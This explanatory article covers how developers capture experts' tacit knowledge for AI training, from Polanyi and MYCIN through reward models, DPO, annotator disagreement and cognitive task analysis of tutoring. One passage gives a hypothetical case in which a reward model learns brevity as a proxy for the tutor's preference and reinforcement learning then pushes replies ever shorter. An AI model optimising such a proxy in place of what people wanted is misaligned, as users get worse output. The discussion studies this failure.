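# Extracting Tacit Human Knowledge and Judgement for AI Training

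## Tacit knowledge and the ways AI systems learn from people

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. AI developers want it because much of what makes someone a good doctor or teacher has never appeared in a manual. They try to capture it through elicitation, which is any procedure that gets knowledge, preferences or judgements out of a person in a usable form. Examples include interviewing people, filming them at work, collecting their ratings and recording their brain activity.

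Take a tutor whose pupil has added one half to one third and written two fifths. The tutor doesn't correct the sum. She asks whether two fifths is more or less than a half, and the child, seeing that the total has come out smaller than one of the numbers that went into it, starts again. If someone asks the tutor afterwards what rule she followed, she may say "get them to check their answer", which is true, but nobody could derive her question from it. (With another child, or with this one close to tears, she would have done something else.)

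*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested a similar situation. The language model GPT-4o replied to a student's error under different kinds of guidance, including a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and guidance drawn from tutoring conversations that contained both novice and expert replies. The experts' actual behaviour was critical to good replies, while a fixed structure based on the experts' own account was counterproductive. The score averaged ratings of how useful, caring and human each reply sounded, and did not measure whether students learned.

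### Polanyi and Collins on what people cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and offers an explanation. A cyclist has what Polanyi called focal awareness of the ride as a whole, and subsidiary awareness of the hundreds of small muscular adjustments it relies on. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person relies on such particulars without being able to tell what they are. It becomes explicit as the person turns attention to the particulars and reasons from them.

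A batsman who looks at the bat loses the stroke, and on Polanyi's account, full attention to the elements of any skill would paralyse it. Asking experts to explain what they do may therefore disrupt the skill an interviewer wants to learn about. Polanyi did allow that outsiders can find some of the elements, for instance by studying a worker's motions, but a learner who has mastered every element must still discover the knack of combining them.

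Polanyi's best evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they named the wrong ones. Yet anyone could easily observe the right syllables once someone pointed them out, so knowledge can be tacit for one person at one moment even if it can be put into words.

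In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) argued that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different kinds of knowledge, which require different methods of capture.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Collins explained in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, that it stays tacit for no deep reason. The expert may be keeping a secret or may not realize that the other person needs to be told. In Collins's early fieldwork, much of what laser builders could learn only from one another was of this kind. A patient interviewer can elicit this knowledge a bit at a time.

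Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. The rider can't describe it, but scientists could in principle. Sensors and video will probably capture it better than asking the rider questions.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and Collins saw no way to make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community that bakes and eats the bread. A recording of one baker captures only that baker's cut-off in one place and year. Tracking the community's standard would require judgements from many people, collected again as the standard changes.

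The three kinds mostly occur together. The tutor's choice of a half as the comparison might be relational (she could explain it if pressed), while her sense of what will humiliate a nine-year-old is surely in large part collective. Knowledge can also be captured without being made explicit. A language model can follow rules of usage that no grammarian has written down, because its training data contain the usage. Collins would not call that knowledge, on the grounds that machines do not share human social life. A developer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but does have to find out whether the model's behaviour matches the community's in cases the data didn't cover.

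### Expert systems and the bottleneck

Early developers of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice by applying if-then rules, tried to get specialists to state what they knew. In the 1970s, a Stanford group built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on antibiotics. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the specialists Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline stated rules at meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly showed them what those rules led to in a working prototype.

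*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the project's history, describes how experts and engineers developed the rules. The expert proposed a rule, and an engineer entered it and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. The expert discussed any failures, tried new cases until the program made another mistake, and then proposed another change. Under one rule, roughly, an organism that is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut is probably a bacteroides. The program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10 and converted an answer of 9 to a weight of 0.9. Some experts found these weights hard to assign until they could see similar rules side by side. They found it easier to say which of two pieces of evidence was stronger than to put a number on either.

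The loop worked, but it was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who led much of the Stanford work, was describing this problem when he wrote of a bottleneck. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. Inference methods already existed, and his group reused one to build PUFF, a lung-diagnosis program, by taking a version of MYCIN and removing the rules about infections. Expert knowledge in a form that a program could use was scarce, but the expert was not holding it back: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing."

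Feigenbaum thought that a second party could extract an expert's tacit knowledge by working through many specific cases. The diagnostic system PUFF partly supports this view. Its engineers used 100 cases and less than 50 hours with one lung physiologist to extract 55 rules, none of which were recorded in any textbook. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the researchers defined a match.

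MYCIN did well too. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers, then had eight outside specialists judge the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. The judges rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for five Stanford faculty specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that interviews had captured some of what experts knew.

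William Clancey discovered what MYCIN's rules left out when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule linked corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system, to particular bacteria in meningitis. Clancey (1981) reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rule contained no reason for the link. MYCIN also had no explanation of why it established meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had left that strategy implicit in the order of the clauses. Specialists can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about why it holds, but MYCIN contained only their conclusions, not the understanding they used to recognize when those conclusions would fail.

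### How human data enter a modern model

Developers of language models rely much less on rules that experts dictate. They collect records of what people do or prefer, and adjust the model to fit them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training changes those probabilities by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often billions of them.

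In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and penalises it for giving a low probability to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The tutor's skill enters the training data only if somebody recorded it in text, but that text includes transcripts of lessons as well as textbooks, so it contains traces of performance along with explanations.

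Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to examples that the developer has picked or paid for. The tutor writes a good reply to the fractions mistake, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply. Her reply is a demonstration, a record of someone doing a task that the model learns to imitate. It shows one good answer, but not which part of the answer mattered or what a slightly worse one would look like.

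Comparisons supply some of that. The tutor reads replies A and B and picks the better, which is explicit feedback, a judgement that she gives deliberately. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each reply a score. The standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted chance that the tutor picks A is 73 per cent. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results.

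Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score can also come from a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. In these cases, human judgement enters through the criteria or the choice of check.

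Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It treats the language model's own change in probability as the score:

score of a reply = β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

The developer sets β, and the scores go into the same preference formula. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the reply the tutor chose and halved that of the one she rejected, the scores differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. That implies only a 53 per cent chance that she prefers the reply she chose. Since she did prefer it, training continues to widen the gap between the scores.

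### What gets lost between the person and the model

All these routes lead from a person to a recorded signal, then to a label or decoder, a training objective and finally the model's behaviour. A decoder is a model that maps a recorded signal to a label, a score or text. Some of the person's knowledge can be lost at each step.

The problem may start with the person, who may lack the judgement in question, be tired or, as Polanyi would expect, judge differently when asked to explain. The recording may also leave out what the judgement depended on. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. A transcript of the fractions lesson has the same weakness because it omits the child's face.

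Labels hold less information than the recording. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, however much thought went into it. Decoders also add guesswork, since if the tutor looks at a sentence for a long time, she may admire it or may be trying to work out what it means.

The training objective rewards agreement with the labels, however the model achieves it. Suppose the tutor compares 100 pairs of replies and always picks the one that exposes the child's misconception, and that in 80 of those pairs this reply is also the shorter one. A reward model that scored only brevity would match her choices 80 times out of 100, and a developer who looked only at the accuracy figure might be satisfied. The developer could tell the two criteria apart only from the 20 pairs in which the better reply is longer, and a data set may contain few such pairs or none.

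The model's behaviour can then magnify a small error. Reinforcement learning against the brevity score would produce shorter and shorter replies, including some shorter than any the tutor had judged.

### What brain recordings measure

Some researchers hope to lose less tacit knowledge by recording the body directly. They use implicit feedback, which means they infer a person's judgement from behaviour or bodily signals that the person did not offer as a judgement. There are five main sources for brain activity.

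| Method | What it measures | Where | How fast | How invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at the scalp from many neurons acting together | Mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer; coarse location | Milliseconds | Electrodes on the scalp |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields from the same kind of activity | Mainly the cortex; often better location than EEG | Milliseconds | No surgery; usually a shielded room |
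| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen, from light passed through the scalp | Outer cortex only; location to a few centimetres | Delay of seconds | Wearable cap |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood flow and oxygen | Whole brain, to a few millimetres | Delay of seconds | No surgery; person lies still in a scanner |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage at or inside the brain, sometimes from single neurons | Only near the electrodes | Milliseconds or less | Surgery |

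The timing column matters a great deal for language. A blood-flow response takes about five seconds to peak, and a tutor reading four words a second reads about 20 words in that time, so the fMRI responses to neighbouring words overlap. EEG can measure her reaction to a single word but can only roughly locate where in the brain it arose.

None of the five records approval or doubt directly. To train a decoder for approval, researchers need moments when they already know the tutor approved. They mostly find out by asking her or by designing a task in which they can assume the answer, and the decoder also learns any mistakes in those labels.

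## Deciding whose judgement is worth capturing

A developer who wants to capture judgement first has to settle what the model should learn, who already has that skill, and how to tell that they have it. The tutor from the fractions lesson may be very good at getting a child to fix a sum on the spot. She sees within a minute whether it worked, and she can try again many times a day. But she may never find out whether the child can still add fractions next year. If the company hiring her wants pupils who remember their fractions, her reputation for fixing mistakes during lessons is only weak evidence that she is the right person.

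### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions seemed to work. The two ended up mostly agreeing, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the cues a person can pick up are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

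Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander with ten years' experience has seen many buildings burn. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts for years and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

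Plentiful feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, an early twentieth-century physician repeatedly and correctly predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was infecting them because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

The conditions apply to tasks, not job titles. Kahneman and Klein discuss an earlier review of professions that listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the good performers and the poor ones. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. A developer who has hired auditors therefore still has to ask which of their judgements to record, and what they normally find out afterwards about whether those judgements were right.

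Asking experts how sure they are won't help much. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. He still felt this way after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. Reputation is somewhat better, and Klein's tradition mostly relies on it, but colleagues can only pick out the best people in a field, and even those people may not have good judgement.

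Years of experience are also imperfect evidence of good judgement. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks and found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their performance, but telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help. Most of these were laboratory tasks, and those that gave people a chance to learn had about 100 practice trials, so the result is weak evidence about what someone learns from a decade of fighting fires. Still, it suggests that a developer should ask how experts learned as well as how many years of experience they have.

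### Policy capturing

If outcomes were recorded, a developer can check an expert's past judgements against them. Often they weren't, and the developer has only the judgements. Policy capturing is a way to study judgements without outcomes. The researcher picks cues that can be written as numbers, collects the expert's judgements on many cases, and fits a simple formula that predicts the judgements from the cues. The weights in the formula are the expert's "policy".

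Suppose the tutor rates how urgently each pupil needs extra help, and this formula fits her ratings best:

urgency = 6 − 0.4 × last test mark + 0.5 × missed homeworks

A pupil with 5 marks out of 10 and two missed homeworks gets 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If the weights describe the teacher's judgement, one missed homework worries her slightly more than one lost mark, though she may never have put it that way.

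In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether such a formula could outperform the person it was modelled on. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from their 11-score personality-test profiles, using an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic (disturbed, but in touch with reality). Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's with the diagnoses.

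The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their formulas averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

The mathematics shows where the gain comes from:

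accuracy of formula = G × Re

accuracy of person = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

G measures how closely the person's formula matches the best formula for the outcome. Re measures how well that best formula predicts the outcome, and Rs measures how well the person's formula predicts their judgements. C measures any skill that neither formula captures, such as an ability to spot unusual combinations of scores.

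For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Re was 0.46, and their product is the formula's 0.31. Multiplying by Rs, which was 0.77, lowers the psychologist's figure to 0.24. The last term adds back about 0.05, for a total close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The psychologists lost about 0.07 by departing from their own formulas, through boredom, tiredness and the like, and regained about 0.05 by noticing something the formulas left out. A developer looking for tacit knowledge should care a lot about that 0.05, which the formula discards.

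Formulas commonly outperform the people whose judgements they model. Across their 259 tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth put people's average accuracy at 0.55 and estimated the formulas' at 0.64. The formulas' advantage shrank when the judges were more expert, when they had to find the cues for themselves, and when they used cues in ways a straight-line formula can't represent. An expert's tacit knowledge is likely to matter most in those same situations.

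### What Dawes found when he randomised the weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes saw the same effect in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.25. In 1971 Dawes suggested that the committee followed valid principles but followed them poorly, and that the formula had extracted those principles.

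A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to generate 10,000 formulas with random weights. Only the direction of each cue was fixed, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. These formulas had an average correlation of 0.39 with the later ratings. Giving every cue equal weight did better still, at 0.48. On Goldberg's patients, random weights scored 0.30, almost the same as the formulas fitted to the psychologists' judgements.

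*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) adds that the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so how much worse the committee did is uncertain. The results with random weights still undermine the idea that the fitted formulas worked by capturing expertise. Formulas whose weights have the same signs tend to give similar answers. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even though each gives more weight to a different cue, and the correlation is higher when X and Y tend to rise together.

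Weights that predict the tutor's ratings well may not describe how she judges. Several quite different sets of weights may predict the ratings about equally well, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which set, if any, is hers. Cases in which the cues conflict, such as a pupil with high marks who never hands in homework, help to distinguish between them.

The experts still contributed, since people had to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did. Anyone who collected only the overall ratings would have missed the useful part of the doctors' expertise.

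A model of an expert can't correct a mistake that the expert makes every time. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts who were too impressed by how a player looked. A formula fitted to their choices would give looks the same undeserved weight for every player, and adding more scouts wouldn't help if they all shared the prejudice. Further training can also magnify this kind of error. In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to that average scored 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that the formula could correct.

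### Why experts disagree

Experts can differ because they are inconsistent, because they have stable personal habits, or because they want different things. A developer can begin to separate these causes by asking people to rate the same cases twice. Suppose three tutors give each of four replies to the fractions mistake a score out of 10, then score them again a month later without seeing their first scores.

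| Reply to the child | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether two fifths is more than a half | 9, then 6 | 8, then 8 | 6, then 6 |
| Works through the whole sum | 4, then 7 | 5, then 5 | 3, then 3 |
| Says bluntly that the answer is wrong, and why | 2, then 5 | 3, then 3 | 7, then 7 |
| Praises the effort and leaves the mistake for next time | 8, then 5 | 7, then 7 | 2, then 2 |

Ana's scores move by three points every time, but her averages are within half a point of Ben's, so she may well share his view and apply it inconsistently. More ratings from Ana would help.

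Carla scores the first two replies two points lower than Ben both times, but they agree about which is better. She is a harsher marker, and a developer can adjust for that.

Ben and Carla, however, twice ranked the last two replies in opposite orders. Their scores average 5 for the blunt reply and 4.5 for the gentle one, so a model trained on the averages would learn that both are middling, which neither tutor believes.

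Even then, the table can't show whether Ben and Carla disagree about facts or values. Carla may think that a child who keeps a mistake for a week will find it harder to unlearn, and Ben may think the delay makes no difference. Following some pupils for a term could settle that factual disagreement. But a follow-up study couldn't settle a disagreement about values, which is what they have if they expect the same results but differ over how much distress is acceptable for the sake of a correct sum.

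Dawes recounts a case in which researchers separated the two. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts, and soon policymakers were arguing about ballistics and the experts about policy. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers only what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers cared about stopping an armed person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The ballistics experts then scored each bullet on those three criteria, but had no say in how much each one mattered. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

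Experts can disagree just as persistently about AI outputs. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, using a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different philosophies. One put safety first, one wanted to keep the person engaged, and one stressed cultural context.

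Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values and that better measurement won't remove it. The interviews and the consistent direction of the differences support this conclusion, although three people are too few to show how common each philosophy is. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that a lack of feedback also contributes. A psychiatrist who rates a reply to an imaginary patient never learns what effect the reply would have had, and few psychiatrists have probably had much chance to learn this elsewhere. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the three psychiatrists' untested guesses about a reply's effect rather than from their values.

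### When to keep disagreement in the data

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic text, describes three ways to train on conflicting labels: using the majority label, the full split of labels, or each person's labels separately.

Suppose two psychiatrists call a reply safe and one calls it unsafe. If the model is trained on the majority label, raising the probability it gives to "safe" from 0.67 to 0.95 cuts the usual training penalty from 0.41 to 0.05, so training pushes it towards certainty. If it is trained on the full split, "safe" gets two thirds of the weight in the penalty and "unsafe" gets one third, and the same change raises the penalty from 0.64 to 1.03. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives "safe" a probability of about 0.67, which matches the share of psychiatrists who chose it.

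*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared training on majority labels with training on the full split of annotators' labels, using arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the subtlest examples, and majority voting tended to label those as containing no such argument. The model trained on majority labels found 61 per cent of the subtle cases, and the one trained on the full split found 71 per cent. The two models also had different training objectives, so keeping the disagreement may not explain the whole improvement.

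*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) offers a cleaner test. Training on the full split of people's judgements reduced the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.082 to 0.019. When the researchers broke the link between each example and its own split, performance collapsed. So the model must have been learning which cases divide people, rather than just becoming less confident about everything.

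Gains in accuracy need more careful interpretation. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that collecting more labels per example often also corrects the majority label. It found that relabelling alone raised accuracy substantially. A fair comparison would therefore also use the new labels to train the majority-vote model.

Still, not every disagreement is worth keeping. Ana's inconsistencies are noise, and a model that reproduced them would be worse. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical method that tries to discard careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups of annotators. It recovered the true labels better than standard pooling did, though this was on synthetic data, where the researchers already knew those labels.

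Disagreement about a fact is worth keeping until the fact is known. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays. They all agreed that part of a lung had collapsed in 32 cases and that it had not in 200, but they disagreed on the rest, which made up more than half the set. Whether the lung had collapsed is a question of fact, so a later scan could settle it. Until then, the disagreement is a fair sign that the X-ray is hard to read.

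For disagreements about values, the split isn't enough, because it shows how many people took each side but not who they were. Two safety-first psychiatrists and one who favours engagement would produce the same 67 per cent as many other panels. Keeping each person's labels avoids this but requires more data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used 20,148 social media posts with three labels each, and trained a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. A developer can then use a technique called jury learning to choose a panel of these modelled annotators and predict its verdict. A clinic could specify how many safety-first psychiatrists sit on the panel, and its patients could ask the clinic to explain that choice.

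## Interviewing experts and checking what they leave out

If a developer asked the chosen tutor how she handles mistakes, her answer would probably be too vague to train a model on. Cognitive task analysis uses structured interviews and observation to reconstruct how an expert makes decisions. According to the website Global Cognition, researchers use over 100 versions of it, but in most they learn the basics of the field, draw out what the expert knows, and then analyse the transcripts.

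### The interview, step by step

One well-known version is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed while working with fire commanders. It starts from a real incident that the expert found hard, because a novice might have done the same thing in an easy case. The tutor might choose the afternoon when a boy who had been adding fractions correctly all week got four sums wrong.

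She tells the story once without interruption. The interviewer then goes back over it and builds a timeline of what the boy wrote, what she said and where she could have acted differently. This can expose gaps. For example, her story goes straight from the boy being stuck to him drawing a pizza, and she has to think before she remembers that she covered the sum with her hand in between.

At each decision, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. Asking what she saw is usually safer than asking "why did you do that?", which invites her to come up with a principle. The interviewer can also change the facts, for example by asking whether she would have covered the sum if the boy had been laughing. If she wouldn't have, his mood was probably one of her cues, even though she hadn't listed it.

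The interviewer also asks what a novice would have got wrong. The tutor says a new tutor would have shown the student the method again, which would have been hopeless because he already knew it and had stopped looking at the page. She had not mentioned where he was looking until the interviewer asked this question.

The interviewer writes everything down as cues, decisions and actions, and the tutor corrects the draft. Then they test it on lessons they haven't discussed. If a stranger following the draft would explain the method when the tutor would cover the sum, the draft is missing something, and the interviewer asks more questions.

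Interviewing experts and checking what they leave out takes time. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide to assessing surgeons, says the analysis should involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months.

Interviews about hard incidents can also misrepresent a job that is mostly routine. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia care, instead used invented scenarios of complex but everyday situations. The researchers drew on earlier observations to chart the overlapping tasks in these situations, then asked experts to reflect on the scenarios.

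Another technique, thinking aloud, depends less on memory. The expert says what is going through her mind as she works, and researchers sort her remarks into categories, such as noticing something or predicting what will happen. A tutor can't do this in front of a child. She could do it while reading a transcript and deciding how to reply, but she wouldn't see the child's face. She may also not mention fast, practised steps, and if the researcher presses her to justify each one, she may start working differently, as Polanyi would expect.

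### How much experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured the gaps in surgeons' accounts of a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it and later interviewed them using cognitive task analysis. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps.

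| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number left out when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |

The experts said how to perform an action, rather than just what to do, for only 13 per cent of the actions. The largest share of omissions was in decisions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to capture judgement.

When the experts first described the operation without prompting, they covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps. A skilled interviewer's questions raised this to 31, which still left out about a third of the list. The true share missing may be higher, because the list itself relied on interviews and would not include a step that every surgeon forgot.

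*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) also found that surgeons who described a complex procedure from memory left out almost 70 per cent of what a novice would need.

Interviewing several experts fills some of the gaps, because they don't all forget the same things. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review of training programmes, found seven articles that described their interviews. In all seven, the researchers interviewed more than one expert, then used discussion or rounds of review to agree on a single account. That is sensible for the steps of an operation, but not for tutors like Ben and Carla, who disagree about blunt replies.

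### What four teachers said about maths mistakes

In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied cognitive task analysis to tutoring. They collected 700 excerpts from real online lessons in which a primary-school child made a maths mistake and a novice tutor replied. Two experienced teachers rewrote some of the novices' replies and discussed the changes every week with a researcher, who asked what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why.

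Their answers led to a framework with three steps. The tutor decides what kind of error the child has made (a guess or a careless slip, for example), picks a strategy such as simplifying the problem, and identifies the intention behind it, such as hinting at the mistake. The two teachers tried the steps on new conversations, and two more teachers found them easy to use. But this is weak evidence that the teachers had been deciding this way all along, because people can fill in a form about their reasons even if the reasons they give weren't the real ones.

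Wang and colleagues also gave the framework to GPT-4. Teachers who didn't know who had written each reply compared it with the novice's original, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

| Who wrote the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Expert teacher | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 with no framework | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's three decisions for that conversation | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 with its own three decisions | 0.84 |
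| GPT-4 with random decisions | 0.26 |

In one conversation, a child said that 15 − 6 was 11. Without the framework, GPT-4 generated a reply congratulating the child on a correct answer. When given the expert's decisions, it generated a suggestion to split 15 into 10 and 5 and subtract 6 from the 10.

The low score for random decisions shows that the decisions have to fit the case. But GPT-4 did just as well with its own decisions as with the experts'. The framework may have helped mainly by making the model diagnose the mistake before it replied, rather than by supplying knowledge that only the experts had.

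### Rules inferred from what the teachers wrote

Cho, Funk and colleagues used the same data to test whether a model could infer the teachers' rules without interviews. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, they gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, each with the novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. They asked it to extract the decisions experts make before responding.

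One typical answer had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and finish with praise.

GPT-4o then replied to 122 conversations it hadn't seen, using different guidance each time. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

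| Guidance | Gain over no guidance |
|---|---|
| Framework from the teacher interviews | 0.470 |
| Rules GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.432 |
| Rules inferred from conversations, three steps only | 0.623 |
| Rules inferred from conversations, any number of steps | 0.716 |

The best inferred rules therefore beat the interview framework by 0.246 points.

A second experiment tested the guidance on 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each wrote replies to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies on usefulness and caring. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.843 points below the experts. The interview framework cut that gap to 0.429. The inferred rules raised the novices' scores by a further 0.517, to 0.088 above the experts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the novices matched the experts.

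Most of the advantage came from caring. The overall gain of 0.246 is the average of gains of 0.448 in caring, 0.119 in sounding human and 0.170 in usefulness, and the usefulness gain could be due to chance. Among the novices, the inferred rules improved caring by 0.818 more than the interview framework did, with no clear difference in usefulness. Two of the eight inferred rules call for praise or encouragement, while the interview framework only lists encouragement as one of many options.

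The teachers may well have practised warmth and forgotten to mention it. But Wang and colleagues had asked the teachers they interviewed to make the novices' replies "more useful and caring". If the teachers who wrote the rest of the data had the same instruction, the warmth GPT-4o found may reflect that instruction rather than the teachers' judgement.

The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the rules and the replies, then scored the replies itself. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors check a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o also scored the experts' own replies 0.675 points below those it wrote with the inferred rules, which is a problem if the experts are supposed to be the standard.

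Some other checks are more encouraging. The inferred rules scored about the same overall as general tutoring tips from a college website, but 0.404 points higher on usefulness. This is the best evidence that GPT-4o learned something about teaching maths from the conversations. The rules also beat the interview framework when the researchers repeated the whole process with two newer Claude models, though the framework did better with the older Claude 3 Haiku.

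The experiment compared two different kinds of document. The inferred rules are instructions that anyone can follow, while the interview framework is a set of options from which an expert in Wang and colleagues' study could choose for each child. So the result doesn't show that interviews are useless, but it gives developers a good reason to collect experts' actual replies as well as their explanations.

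### When a language model asks the questions

Programs that interview experts are older than language models. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, describes one that he built in the 1980s. It monitored experts as they completed a task and asked them to justify their decisions. But before it could interview a cardiac surgeon, it needed enough knowledge of diagnosis for the surgeon to work through a case. Language models already have some knowledge of most fields, so they can start asking questions straight away.

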